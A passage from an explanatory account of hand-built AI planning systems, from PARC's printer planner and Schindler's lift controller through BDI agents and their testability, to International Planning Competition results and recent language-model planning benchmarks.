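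DARPA's 1997 survey lists Pilot's Associate among the technologies that passed to the Air Force. According to the Good Science Project, some of its components and lessons went into later systems, but the Associate itself never flew in a standard cockpit. Both accounts can be true if a technology can count as transferred without becoming a working product.

### A printer that plans every sheet

PARC, the research centre Xerox founded in Palo Alto, built planners for machines whose parts were all known in advance. In a 2011 journal article, Wheeler Ruml, Minh Do, Rong Zhou and Markus Fromherz described one that controlled modular printers. These printers combine several print engines with many small paper-handling units, so that a sheet can take different routes through the machine. One prototype had about 170 separately controlled modules, including four print engines.

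The model consists of operators that describe what each module can do. The operator for a print engine, for example, would require a sheet at the engine's entrance, reserve the engine for a few seconds, and leave the sheet at the exit with an image on it. The goal for a sheet specifies the images on each side, the tray it should end in, and its place in the order of the job.

The planner handles one new sheet at a time. It searches backwards from the finished sheet in its tray to a blank sheet in a feeder, through operators that could have produced each state. As it searches, it adds timing constraints so that the new sheet never needs a module while another sheet is using it. It prefers plans that finish the job sooner. Requests can arrive several times a second, so the planner has only a fraction of a second for each one. If a module fails, it has to find new routes for sheets that are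 already moving.

Ruml and colleagues reported that their program was hundreds of times faster than the best general planners of the day and often found better plans. It also needed no hand-written advice like that in XCON's rules. In a 2005 paper, Ruml, Do and Fromherz had explained that the problem was manageable because workable schedules are easy to find, a plan need not be the best possible, and the machine usually does what the plan requires.

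The planner controlled several commercial prototypes, and its developers credited it with making a new product architecture possible, but they did not claim that customers had bought a printer that used it.

### Lifts that know where everyone is going

In the 1990s, the Swiss lift manufacturer Schindler introduced a system in which passengers key in their destination at a terminal in the lobby, which tells each of them which lift to take. The controller therefore has every passenger's destination before they board, which an ordinary call button does not provide.

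Jana Koehler and Kilian Schuster of Schindler showed in 2000 how to treat the control of such a lift as a planning problem. In PDDL, the basic model needs only three operators, for going up, going down and stopping. This is a version of the one for stopping:

```
(:action stop
  :parameters   (?f - floor)
  :precondition (lift-at ?f)
  :effect (and
    (forall (?p - passenger)
      (when (and (boarded ?p) (destin ?p ?f))
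            (and (served ?p) (not (boarded ?p)))))
    (forall (?p - passenger)
      (when (and (origin ?p ?f) (not (served ?p)))
            (boarded ?p)))))
```

When the lift stops at a floor, everyone on board who wanted that floor gets out and counts as served, and everyone waiting there gets in. The goal is to serve every passenger.

The planner treats special services as extra conditions on the elevator's stops. A hotel may want an important guest to travel without intermediate stops, an office may want to keep visitors off certain floors, and a prison may need to keep two groups of people apart. The engineer adds a condition and the planner finds sequences of stops that satisfy it, whereas with a conventional control program the engineer would have to work out how each rule affects the rest of the code.

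The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of passengers. Five passengers with different starting floors and destinations need ten stops, which can be ordered in 113,400 ways, since each passenger has to get in before getting out. With eight passengers there are about 82 billion possible orders. The terminal has to name a lift while the passenger is standing in front of it, so the controller has perhaps a second to choose. Koehler and Daniel Ottiger described in 2002 how Schindler's developers dealt with this. Each lift had its own planner, a search program specialised for this problem, which kept each planning problem small. The planner worked out how well its lift could fit in the new passenger, and the system then assigned the passenger to the lift with the best result.

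Koehler and Ottiger presented the planner as a development project. Schindler still sells destination control, but this does not show that its products contain the planner.

The operator also rests on the false assumption that everyone waiting gets in. Some passengers walk away, take the wrong lift, or bring a friend who has not keyed in a floor. The consequences are mild, because the lift makes a wasted stop or is fuller than expected, and the planner can make a new plan for the next request.

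### Systems in service today

Many hand-built planners and schedulers attract little attention because each does one job for one organisation. Reid Smith had spent 30 years on the programme committee of a conference on deployed AI. He told the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers that the conference's papers concerned "specific solutions to specific problems", such as scheduling for manufacturing at Ford.

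One current example is Surtrac, a traffic-signal controller from Stephen Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon, which had also produced the Barrel Allocator. Cameras or other sensors detect vehicles approaching a junction, and the software groups them into clusters. It treats each cluster as a job with an arrival time and a duration, and the junction as a machine that can do one job at a time and loses a few seconds whenever it switches between directions. It finds an order that keeps total waiting low, sends a forecast of the outgoing traffic to neighbouring junctions, and replans every few seconds as new data arrives. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the developers measured travel times about 25% shorter than under the previous signal timings. Miovision, a Canadian traffic-technology company, bought the business in 2022 and sells the system to cities. NASA's Perseverance rover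 has also used an onboard planner on Mars since 2023.

### When a hand-written model pays

The successful systems have several conditions in common, and Pilot's Associate lacked most of them.

| System | World to model | Source of data | Who or what catches errors | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | transport routes, ships and aircraft | existing military databases | planners | hours |
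| PARC's printer planner | a machine of known parts | print jobs and sensors | sensors, then replanning | under a second |
| Schindler's lift planner | lifts in one building | keypads | replanning | about a second |
| Surtrac | road junctions | vehicle detectors | frequent replanning | seconds |
| Pilot's Associate | air combat against an opponent | aircraft sensors and speech | the pilot | seconds |

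The most important condition is a bounded world. The qualification problem is mild inside a printer, because it has a limited number of parts and their manufacturer knows what each one does. A manufacturer can also change the world to fit the model. Schindler put keypads in elevator lobbies so that passengers would enter their destinations, which a planner could then use. Air combat is harder to model because a pilot's opponent has every reason to do something the designers did not foresee.

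The bounded world also makes hand-written models easy to reuse. If a customer buys a printer with three engines instead of four, the developers can remove the operators for the missing engine and leave the rest unchanged.

It also helps if the facts are already in a form that a program can use. DART was developed quickly largely because the military already had files of locations, unit types and equipment, and standard codes for describing shipments. The files contained mistakes, so DART needed queries to find them, but its developers didn't have to interview experts to learn facts such as a tank's weight. Pilot's Associate, by contrast, had to infer its most important facts, such as what another aircraft was doing, from imperfect sensor readings.

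A system is easier to maintain when its vocabulary is stable. The predicates for a lift have hardly changed since 2000, because people still wait, get in and get out. XCON met the other conditions and was profitable, but it became harder to maintain because DEC's products kept changing.

Finally, something has to catch the model's mistakes before they do serious damage. DART relied on a person with time to look at a graph, and the printer relied on a sensor that detected jams. Pilot's Associate also had a person in charge, but a pilot in combat has only seconds to judge whether advice is wrong, and uses the system because there is too much to attend to.

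Two DARPA projects provide something close to a controlled comparison. The Navy's fleet battle management system came from the same programme as Pilot's Associate, in the same years, and also consisted of five expert systems. Its developers set up a test room at Pearl Harbor, near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and reported what was wrong. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 the system had cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and its first expert system soon went into operation monitoring ships in the Pacific. The fleet's environment was not small and also included opponents, but the data arrived in machine-readable form, the software mostly answered questions about the state of the Navy's own ships, and officers had time to check the answers.

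These conditions are not sufficient. JFACC and JAGUAR had professional users and much of their data was machine-readable, but they failed because they did not fit the software the Air Force already used. DART avoided this problem because it could import a plan from the central system, by magnetic tape if necessary, and export the edited version in the same format. People could therefore try it without replacing the old system.

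Programs that learn from examples have since made one of the conditions easier to meet, because they can turn camera images and speech into the structured data that a planner needs. This would have removed some of the obstacles that stopped Pilot's Associate. These programs do not make an opponent predictable or identify which predicates the author of a model should include.

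## Belief-desire-intention agents in airports and combat simulation

Pilot's Associate never became good enough to advise real fighter pilots, but Australian researchers wrote programs that flew simulated fighters, and defence analysts used them. These programs were belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which respond to events by choosing from a library of hand-written plans. They descended from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI in the mid-1980s. Georgeff then moved to the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, whose staff wrote a successor called dMARS. In the late 1990s another Melbourne company, Agent Oriented Software, began selling JACK, which follows the same design and lets programmers write plans in an extended form of Java.

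### Choosing a plan step by step

Suppose an agent is responsible for one aircraft approaching an airport, and the aircraft has to land a few minutes later than expected. Rao and Georgeff mention several ways to adjust an arrival, including changing speed, lengthening the route and holding. A small invented library for this task might look like this:

```
SLOW     trigger: goal "delay the aircraft"
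         context: the aircraft is more than 100 km away
         body:    ask the pilot to slow down; check the new arrival time

DETOUR   trigger: goal "delay the aircraft"
         context: the airspace beside the route is clear
         body:    achieve "agree a longer route"; check the new arrival time

HOLD     trigger: goal "delay the aircraft"
         context: the holding area has room
         body:    send the aircraft to circle there; release it on time

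PROPOSE  trigger: goal "agree a longer route"
         context: the pilot is in radio contact
         body:    suggest a route; wait for the pilot to accept
```

The agent receives the goal of delaying the aircraft as an event. It finds the plans with a matching trigger, SLOW, DETOUR and HOLD, and checks their contexts against its current beliefs. The aircraft is only 60 km away, so the agent rules out SLOW. It adopts DETOUR, whose first step posts a subgoal that triggers PROPOSE. If the pilot refuses the new route, PROPOSE fails. No other plan handles that subgoal, so the subgoal fails, and DETOUR fails as a result.

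The agent then returns to the original goal and rechecks the contexts of the plans it has not yet tried. If the holding area has room, the agent adopts HOLD. Without a record of failed plans, it could keep choosing DETOUR forever.

A classical planner that reaches a dead end can go back to an earlier state, because it searches only in a model. A BDI agent can't, because it has already acted and the aircraft has meanwhile flown closer to the airport. The agent also doesn't predict what a plan will do, so it can't foresee that negotiating a detour may use up the time in which holding was still possible. But it largely escapes the frame problem, because it can sense the result of an action instead of working out what the action left unchanged.

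Rao and Georgeff's theory of BDI agents assumed that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no program can compute. PRS therefore stores only simple facts about the present. It can record that a valve is closed, but not that either the valve or its gauge is broken.

### From shuttle thrusters to simulated pilots

An early application of PRS was the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turned the spacecraft in orbit. NASA's existing malfunction procedures for astronauts translate easily into plans. The alarm becomes the trigger, the state of the valves becomes the context, and the list of switches to set becomes the body. The developers tested PRS on a simulation of the thrusters. Rao and Georgeff list shuttle diagnosis among the large-scale applications, but there seems to be no published account of PRS handling a fault during a flight.

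At busy Australian airports, controllers called flow directors speed up or slow down arriving aircraft to keep the runway in constant use without overloading it. The OASIS air-traffic system had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for the whole airport, including a sequencer, a wind modeller and a trajectory checker. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once.

The sequencer calculated a landing order and a time for each aircraft, and each aircraft's agent looked for a trajectory that would meet its time. The developers limited the options by including only the most fuel-efficient trajectories in the plan library. Even when the wind changed, the sequencer kept its schedule until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. This rule is one answer to the much-studied question of when an agent should drop an intention.

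In 1995 OASIS was running in parallel evaluation trials at Sydney airport on live radar data. It remained a prototype. Airservices Australia, which runs the country's air traffic control, later used a French program called MAESTRO to sequence arrivals.

The simulated pilots did go into use. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation advised the air force on tactics and equipment, partly by running simulated air battles many times. Its older simulation used FORTRAN rules to represent the pilots' reasoning. Rao and Georgeff report that changing a tactic took two months with these rules and less than a day with the dMARS plans that replaced them. The organisation's analysts used a later dMARS simulator, SWARMM, to study whole air missions. In 2001 Clinton Heinze and colleagues described two more agent-based simulations the analysts were using, for maritime patrol and surveillance.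 Soar-based synthetic pilots did similar work in American exercises.

This method suits a simulator better than an airport. A simulator's programmers know everything that can happen in it, and if a plan is bad, they only have to run the simulation again. An air-traffic authority has to be much surer of a program before relying on it, though the published record does not show whether this is why OASIS stopped at trials.

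NASA later put a related kind of agent into service. *NASA's OCA Mirroring System* (Sierhuis and Clancey, 2009) describes software that supports the mission-control officer who sends files to and from the International Space Station. From 8 July 2008 its agents copied files between computers around the clock and wrote large parts of the officer's handover log. The agents are written in Brahms, which resembles a BDI language in that agents hold beliefs and choose activities whose conditions match those beliefs.

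### Faster to write, harder to sell

Rao and Georgeff attribute the quick changes of tactics to a high-level language that let users express what they knew as beliefs, desires and intentions without mastering low-level programming. They also say that maintenance is easier because a programmer can add a plan for a special case without editing the others. McDermott had hoped XCON's rules would have the same property.

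Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006), all employees of Agentis, reported similar savings in business software. They said the company's BDI platform improved developers' productivity by 350% on average, and by more than 500% for Java coding alone. The air-combat figure also comes from developers, and part of that gain may have come from leaving FORTRAN, which was poorly suited to the job.

The car maker Daimler's prototype for managing engineering changes had about 60 goals in up to seven levels, 85 plans and about 100 variables that the plans' contexts could refer to. Birgit Burmeister and colleagues reported in 2008 that programmers could change and test the model quickly. But setting one variable could activate many goals and skip others, and one of the biggest challenges was finding contexts that gave the right behaviour in all ten test scenarios. Adding a plan doesn't alter the text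 of the others but can change when they run, a problem XCON's maintainers also had with rules.

Pechoucek and Thompson (2006) wrote in *Agents in Industry* that agent technology had suffered from hype and lost momentum despite some successful case studies. In a 2008 review, Pechoucek and Vladimír Mařík listed reasons including low awareness in industry, disappointment among early adopters who had expected too much, immature development tools and the risk of buying something unproven on a large scale. These accounts cover agent software of all kinds, most of it not BDI, so they only suggest why BDI systems remained rare. Poor documentation of successes probably contributed. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) needed a real application to analyse for *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, but found that many published reports gave too little detail about the program's internals, and they settled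 on Daimler's application.

### Six paths, then 162, then trillions

Winikoff and Cranefield asked whether anyone could test a BDI agent thoroughly. They counted execution paths, the different sequences of successful and failed actions a program can produce.

Take a goal with two plans, each consisting of a single action, *a* or *b*. If the agent never tries a second plan, there are four paths, because it chooses *a* or *b* and the action succeeds or fails. With failure recovery there are six:

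```
goal achieved:   a
                 b
                 a fails, then b
                 b fails, then a
goal fails:      a fails, then b fails
                 b fails, then a fails
```

Now make this small goal a subgoal. A plan one level up carries out an action, achieves the subgoal and carries out another action. It can succeed in four ways, one for each successful path through the subgoal. It can fail in seven: the opening action fails (1 way), the subgoal fails (2 ways), or the subgoal succeeds and the last action fails (4 ways). If the top goal has two such plans, the totals are:

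```
successful paths:  2 × 4  +  2 × 7 × 4  =  64
failed paths:      2 × 7 × 7            =  98
```

In the first line, 2 × 4 counts the cases where the first plan chosen succeeds, and 2 × 7 × 4 counts those where it fails and the other succeeds. The program has only eight actions but 162 paths, compared with 14 without recovery. Winikoff and Cranefield wrote both programs in JACK, which produced exactly the 6 and 162 paths that their analysis predicted.

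The number of paths grows very quickly from there. The table gives Winikoff and Cranefield's counts of successful paths for two artificial programs and for Daimler's, on the cautious assumption that each of Daimler's lowest-level plans has only one action.

| Program | Goals | Successful paths without recovery | Successful paths with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan | 21 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |
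| Three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan | 91 | 1,594,323 | about 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Daimler's prototype | 57 | 294,912 | about 970 billion |

The 21-goal program also has about 18 trillion failed paths. At a thousand tests a second, running every path once would take nearly 800 years. An ordinary program of the same size, with 62 statements and no loops, has at most about 7 billion paths, and typical ones have far fewer. Limiting the failures does not help much, since the 91-goal program still has about 10⁴⁸ successful paths in which no more than a tenth of the actions fail.

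Many software engineers settle for running every branch of a program at least once instead of covering every path. Three tests would do that for the program with six paths, and larger programs also need far fewer tests this way. Winikoff and Cranefield argue for the stricter standard of covering every path because a BDI agent's history matters. HOLD might work whenever the agent tries it first but fail after a rejected detour, because the aircraft is then too close to the airport. Tests that cover every branch could miss that combination.

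Test results are also hard to judge, because a path through the program can succeed without being correct. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, an agent controlling a junction achieves its goal by setting every traffic light to green. The program records a success, and a tester would need a separate specification to identify the error.

They conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. Disabling recovery would reduce the number of paths but remove the main advantage of these agents. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program instead of sampling its behaviour, could handle only quite small agent systems when they wrote. They suggest treating an agent somewhat like a pilot or surgeon, whom nobody can test in every situation either, and adding safeguards such as a second check. Their result doesn't support using a neural network instead, since it has no tree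 of goals and plans to count.

### When no plan fits

Recovery makes a program much less likely to fail when individual actions go wrong. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that if each action in the 91-goal program fails 5% of the time, recovery cuts the top goal's chance of failure from 72% to 0.81%. With recovery, the goal fails only if all the alternatives fail too.

That calculation assumes that the library always contains a plan for the situation. If each time the agent looks for a plan there is a 5% chance that none of the remaining ones applies, the top goal fails 12.8% of the time, and with a 1% chance it fails 2.6% of the time. Winikoff and Cranefield consider the effect small as long as such gaps are much rarer than failed actions. The 5% and 1% are illustrative assumptions, and no one seems to have measured how often a deployed agent ran out of plans.

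A BDI agent is brittle when none of its plans work. In the example, if the pilot has refused a detour and the holding area is full, the agent has nothing left to try. A human controller might let a later aircraft land first, but none of the agent's plans include such a swap, and it cannot work one out from what it knows about aircraft. A classical planner could, if its operators covered landing order.

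Authors can add a plan that always applies, such as one that alerts the controller. This prevents a silent failure, but someone must be available to take over. A missing context condition is a more serious gap. If no context mentions fuel, the agent may send an aircraft that is short of fuel to the holding area because HOLD still applies.

### Language models and the plan library

BDI programmers still write most plans by hand. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) proposes to generate them for AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language. A person states the goal in a logic that can express what some agents can achieve regardless of what the others do, and a program derives the plans. The plans take the other agents into account, but someone still has to formally describe what every agent can do.

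Other researchers have kept the hand-written plans and let the agent learn when to use them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* covers work by Dhirendra Singh and colleagues, whose agents learned context conditions from the outcomes of earlier attempts. A plan can fail because it was wrong for the situation or because the agent chose badly among the plans for one of its subgoals, so the agent has to try enough combinations before it can conclude that the plan was wrong.

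Language models can help with matching too. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English. A model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another is used to check whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's context. A context of "the runway is slippery" could then match a belief that ice covers the runway, without a hand-written rule connecting them. Developers can change a plan by editing a sentence, without retraining a network. However, the match is now a statistical judgment that may be wrong, whereas PRS made an exact comparison.

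The most direct way to supply a missing plan is to have a language model write one while the agent is running, and the same survey of machine learning in BDI agents includes work of this kind. For the delayed aircraft, the model might well suggest swapping two landings. But nobody would have reviewed the new plan or tested the paths it adds to the program. The program also could not check whether the plan had achieved its goal, because a procedural goal like those in PRS has no success condition.

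Designers of language-model agents often use the same vocabulary of goals, plans and memory. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the older concepts as reinterpreted through language models, not discarded. The resemblance is only partial, because a language model can write down a plan and then do something else, whereas the short, inspectable program in PRS will not start a plan whose context is false. How closely language-model agents keep to a written goal has to be tested.

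*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes restoring the explicit control used in belief-desire-intention agents. A language model may summarise the situation and draft plans, but a surrounding program uses explicit rules to choose which plans to adopt, check whether their conditions still hold, and decide when to reconsider them. A human may have to approve a plan before the agent adopts it.

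This would also preserve some of the readability of BDI agents. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) shows how a program can use the tree of goals and plans to explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. If asked why it sent the aircraft to hold instead of slowing it down, the agent in the example could answer that the aircraft was too close, which is the condition that excluded SLOW.

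The surrounding program can enforce only the conditions someone has given it. If a drafted plan sends the aircraft through a military training area, the program will block the plan only if a rule covers restricted airspace and the agent's beliefs include where that airspace is.

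## The International Planning Competition: how far search scales

A classical planner assembles plans from operators, so it avoids the gaps in a BDI agent's plan library, but it has to search for each plan. Since 1998, researchers have measured how well planners do this at the International Planning Competition (IPC), held every two or three years. The organisers write tasks in PDDL, and teams submit general-purpose planners. In most tracks, a planner gets 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

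People who say that symbolic planning scales badly may mean that a task has too many states, that it has too many possible actions, or that people have to write too much by hand. Planners have handled these three problems to very different degrees.

### Too many states

In a delivery task with 20 cities, five trucks and ten packages, each truck can be in any city, which gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, arrangements of trucks. Each package can be in any city or truck, which gives 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, arrangements of packages. The task therefore has about 3 × 10²⁰ states. A program that examined a billion states per second would need nearly 10,000 years to get through them all, and an eleventh package would make that 25 times longer.

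Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory (at most polynomial in the length of the problem's description), however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class, so a fast method for every planning problem would also give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but very few computer scientists expect one.

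Planning is difficult partly because a short problem can require an extremely long plan. Suppose 50 facts stand for the digits of a binary number, and each digit has an operator that changes it from 0 to 1 and resets all the lower digits to 0, but only when those lower digits are all 1. Getting from all zeros to all ones then requires counting through every number in between, which takes about 10¹⁵ steps, although the problem fits on a few pages. Adding quantities such as fuel makes planning harder still. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) point out in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that planning with numbers is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine, for every problem, whether a plan exists.

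Bylander's theorem describes the hardest problems that people can write in the notation, and deliveries are not among them. If a road joins every pair of cities, one truck can fetch and deliver the packages one at a time. That takes at most four steps per package, or 40 in all, and finding such a plan needs no clever search. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, because the planner has to compare ways of sharing the packages among the trucks. The competition therefore has separate tracks for optimal planners, which must return a lowest-cost plan, and satisficing planners, which may return any valid plan but score more for lower-cost ones. A third track, called agile, scores planners only on how quickly they find a plan.

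The theorem also applies to neural networks given the same problems, so worst-case hardness alone cannot explain why the field moved from hand-built symbolic agents to learned systems.

### Too many actions

Before searching, most planners fill in the blanks of every operator with every suitable combination of objects, a step called grounding. The delivery task has only 3,900 actions after grounding: 1,900 drives, 1,000 ways to load and 1,000 ways to unload.

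The number of ways to fill in an operator's parameters grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose an operator uses a forklift to move a package from one truck to another in some city. It has five parameters, so with 100 objects there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, ways to fill them in. Even at one byte each, these would not fit within the competition's 8 GiB memory limit.

Most of the combinations make no sense, such as those with a city in the place of a forklift. If the 100 objects are 60 packages, ten trucks, 20 cities and ten forklifts, restricting each blank in the operator to one type leaves about 1.1 million combinations. If each forklift also stays in one city, 54,000 remain. Planners find such reductions automatically from types and from facts that no action can change.

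This works badly when nothing stays fixed. The 2023 competition's Labyrinth domain was based on a board game in which the walls of a maze move between turns. A robot may eventually be able to step between almost any two places, so the planner can rule out very few moves in advance. Scorpion Maidu, one of the two winners of the satisficing track, scored zero on Labyrinth. Lifted planners avoid the problem by working on the operators directly and filling in blanks only as needed, but they are usually slower at each step. Lifted planners dominated the 2020 track for hierarchical planning, which uses recipes like those in SIPE-2, but grounded planners took most of the top places in 2023.

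### Too much to write

The delivery domain needs three operators whether the company has five trucks or 500. The model grows when it has to cover more kinds of things, such as refrigerated goods, drivers' hours or customs checks, and no search method reduces the work of writing it. The competition does not measure that work, because the organisers or other researchers write the domains.

In 2023 the organisers tried to make domains easier to write by encouraging authors to use convenient forms of PDDL, including "or" conditions and goals that require something to be false. Several planners could not handle these, so Taitler and colleagues also supplied automatic translations into simpler PDDL. Planners often did better on the translations, even when they supported the original forms, so the model that is easiest to write is often not the easiest to search. In the optimal track, 11 of the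 22 entries had poor or no support for effects that happen only under some condition, like the passengers leaving a lift in Schindler's operator.

### Ignoring what actions undo

Most planners search forward from the starting state with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. A simple method, greedy best-first search, always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. With a good heuristic, it may look at a few hundred of the 3 × 10²⁰ states.

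A general planner has to work out its estimates from the operators, because they are its only information about deliveries. The most influential way to do this is delete relaxation, in which the planner ignores the actions' delete lists. In this simplified problem, a truck that drives from Paris to London ends up in both cities. Facts only accumulate, so no action undoes the effect of another or needs repeating, and the planner can quickly find a plan. It uses the length of that plan as its estimate for the real problem.

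For the delivery from Paris to London, the planner applies every possible action in rounds until the goal appears:

```
start:          truck at Paris, package at Paris
after round 1:  + package in truck, truck at London
after round 2:  + package at London
```

It then works backwards. Unloading the package in London required both the package to be in the truck and the truck to be in London. Loading put the package in the truck, and driving brought the truck to London. The relaxed plan has these three actions, so the estimate is three.

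The truck can now either load the package or drive off without it. The planner computes an estimate for the state after each:

| First action | Relaxed plan from there | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| load the package | drive, unload | 2 | 2 |
| drive off empty | drive back, load, unload | 3 | 4 |

The second estimate is too low because, in the relaxed problem, the truck is still in London after driving back to Paris, so it does not need to return to London with the package. But the estimates still rank the two actions correctly, so the search loads the package.

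The method fails when the difficulty is managing resources that get used up. In Spanner, a domain from the competition's learning track, a worker walks down a corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at a gate at the far end. Each spanner works only once, and the worker cannot walk back. When delete lists are ignored, a single spanner can tighten all the nuts, so the heuristic does not guide the planner to collect a second. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results for six standard heuristics on 90 Spanner tasks. Searches with each heuristic solved 30 tasks, the same number as a search with no heuristic.

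Planners can also guide their search with landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. If the only road into London runs through Calais, then having a truck at Calais is a landmark for every truck delivery to London. In the larger task, each package that starts in the wrong city must be in one of the five trucks at some point, though it doesn't matter which one. A planner can find many such landmarks automatically and count how many it still has to achieve. Loading a package reduces the count even though the package is no nearer to its destination.

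### From FF to the winners of 2023

Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built the planner FF on delete relaxation, and it did best of the fully automatic planners in the 2000 competition. FF used the relaxed plan both to estimate the distance to the goal and to choose which actions to try first. LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, won the satisficing track in 2008, and a new version won in 2011. LAMA alternates between FF's heuristic and landmark counting during the search, so that one can make progress when the other is misleading. After finding a plan, it spends the remaining time looking for plans with a lower total action cost.

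Twelve years later, LAMA was still close to the front. The organisers ran it in 2023 as a baseline outside the competition. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, give the scores for seven new domains, where each task was worth at most one point:

| Planner | Satisficing score |
|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (joint winner) | 71.86 |
| Levitron (joint winner) | 71.79 |
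| Fast Downward Stone Soup | 70.88 |
| LAMA | 68.76 |

In the agile track LAMA scored 40.28, and the winner, DecStar, scored 40.25. Scorpion Maidu adds width search, which favours states with combinations of facts that the search has not seen before. Like the other 2023 winners, it builds on the Fast Downward planning system, as does LAMA.

The small gap suggests that progress in general satisficing search had slowed, but it is weak evidence. Fišer and Pommerening asked readers not to treat the winners as the state of the art, and seven domains cannot represent all planning problems. Results also varied greatly across domains. The planner with by far the best Labyrinth score, 14.14, finished near the bottom overall, and DecStar won the agile track without having the best score in any domain. Many entries are therefore portfolios, which divide the time among several planners.

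Optimal planning is harder still. The winner, Ragnarok, solved 77 tasks. A baseline with no heuristic solved 50 and outscored half of the competing planners, though some of those fell behind because they could not handle the conditional effects in the Rubik's Cube domain.

### Language models on the same kind of task

Chat models can now attempt these tasks with no search program. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 learning track and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some had as many as 477 blocks to stack or 470 lift passengers to carry.

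Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no access to tools. A separate program, VAL, checked whether each plan was executable and reached the goal. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

The researchers then repeated the test with every name in the files replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, which treats `drive` and `xq7` as arbitrary labels, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about driving.

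| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none. Corrêa and Seipp helped develop Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

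GPT-5 and LAMA drew overall, but their results differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved only 15, as one would expect from a planner that relies on delete relaxation. In Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, GPT-5 solved 38 tasks and LAMA 18. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. GPT-5 was weakest in Floortile, where robots must paint a pattern on a floor without trapping themselves. LAMA also did poorly there, solving only ten tasks. GPT-5 was also weak in Rovers, where it solved 14 tasks to LAMA's 34, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where it solved 15 to LAMA's 21.

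Results on tasks with scrambled names are better evidence of reasoning, because a model cannot solve those tasks by recalling how deliveries usually go. Corrêa and colleagues caution that a model may still recognise a well-known domain. Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, has been in textbooks for decades, and its operators have the same structure under any names. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with scrambled names (28) than with the original ones (21). Across all domains, it used many more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, when the names were meaningless.

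The models also use far more computing than LAMA, which ran on one processor core. By the researchers' estimate, DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. GPT-5's answers cost about $100 in total, which is cheap for a one-off problem but expensive for a printer that has to plan several sheets a second. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so a checker like VAL has to verify it. If the model finds no plan, one may still exist.

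These results concern search only, because the models were given operators, a starting state and a goal that people had already written. Researchers use different experiments to test whether a model can write the operators itself.

### "LLMs can't plan"

The results overturned a view that had recently seemed well supported. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University created PlanBench in 2022 to measure how well language models plan. Early models failed most of its 600 Blocksworld tasks, though each had only three to five blocks. The group attributed the successes to approximate retrieval, in which a model recalls something similar from its training data instead of working out what each action changes. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions, conventional models failed almost completely.

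In "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that a language model should suggest plans and external programs should check them. The programs send any errors back to the model until a plan passes every check.

OpenAI's o1, released that September and trained to reason at length before answering, was the first serious challenge. The Decoder reports that o1 solved 97.8% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On the disguised version it reached 52.8%. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their colleague Kaya Stechly replied that o1 was a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system from the ones they had criticised. According to a summary published as *LLMs Still Can't Plan*, they also noted that o1 became less accurate as plans grew longer, and that an ordinary planner solved every disguised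 task. They did not consider o1's gains general or robust.

The objection about robustness has become much weaker since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names changed, on problems up to a hundred times the size of PlanBench's. The proposal to pair a model with a checker has held up much better, and Corrêa and colleagues did this by checking every plan with VAL.

Language models without long reasoning still plan poorly. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) covers four open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They solved between 0% and 40% of 40 Blocksworld tasks and none of 40 delivery tasks.

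### How a model can outrun a planner

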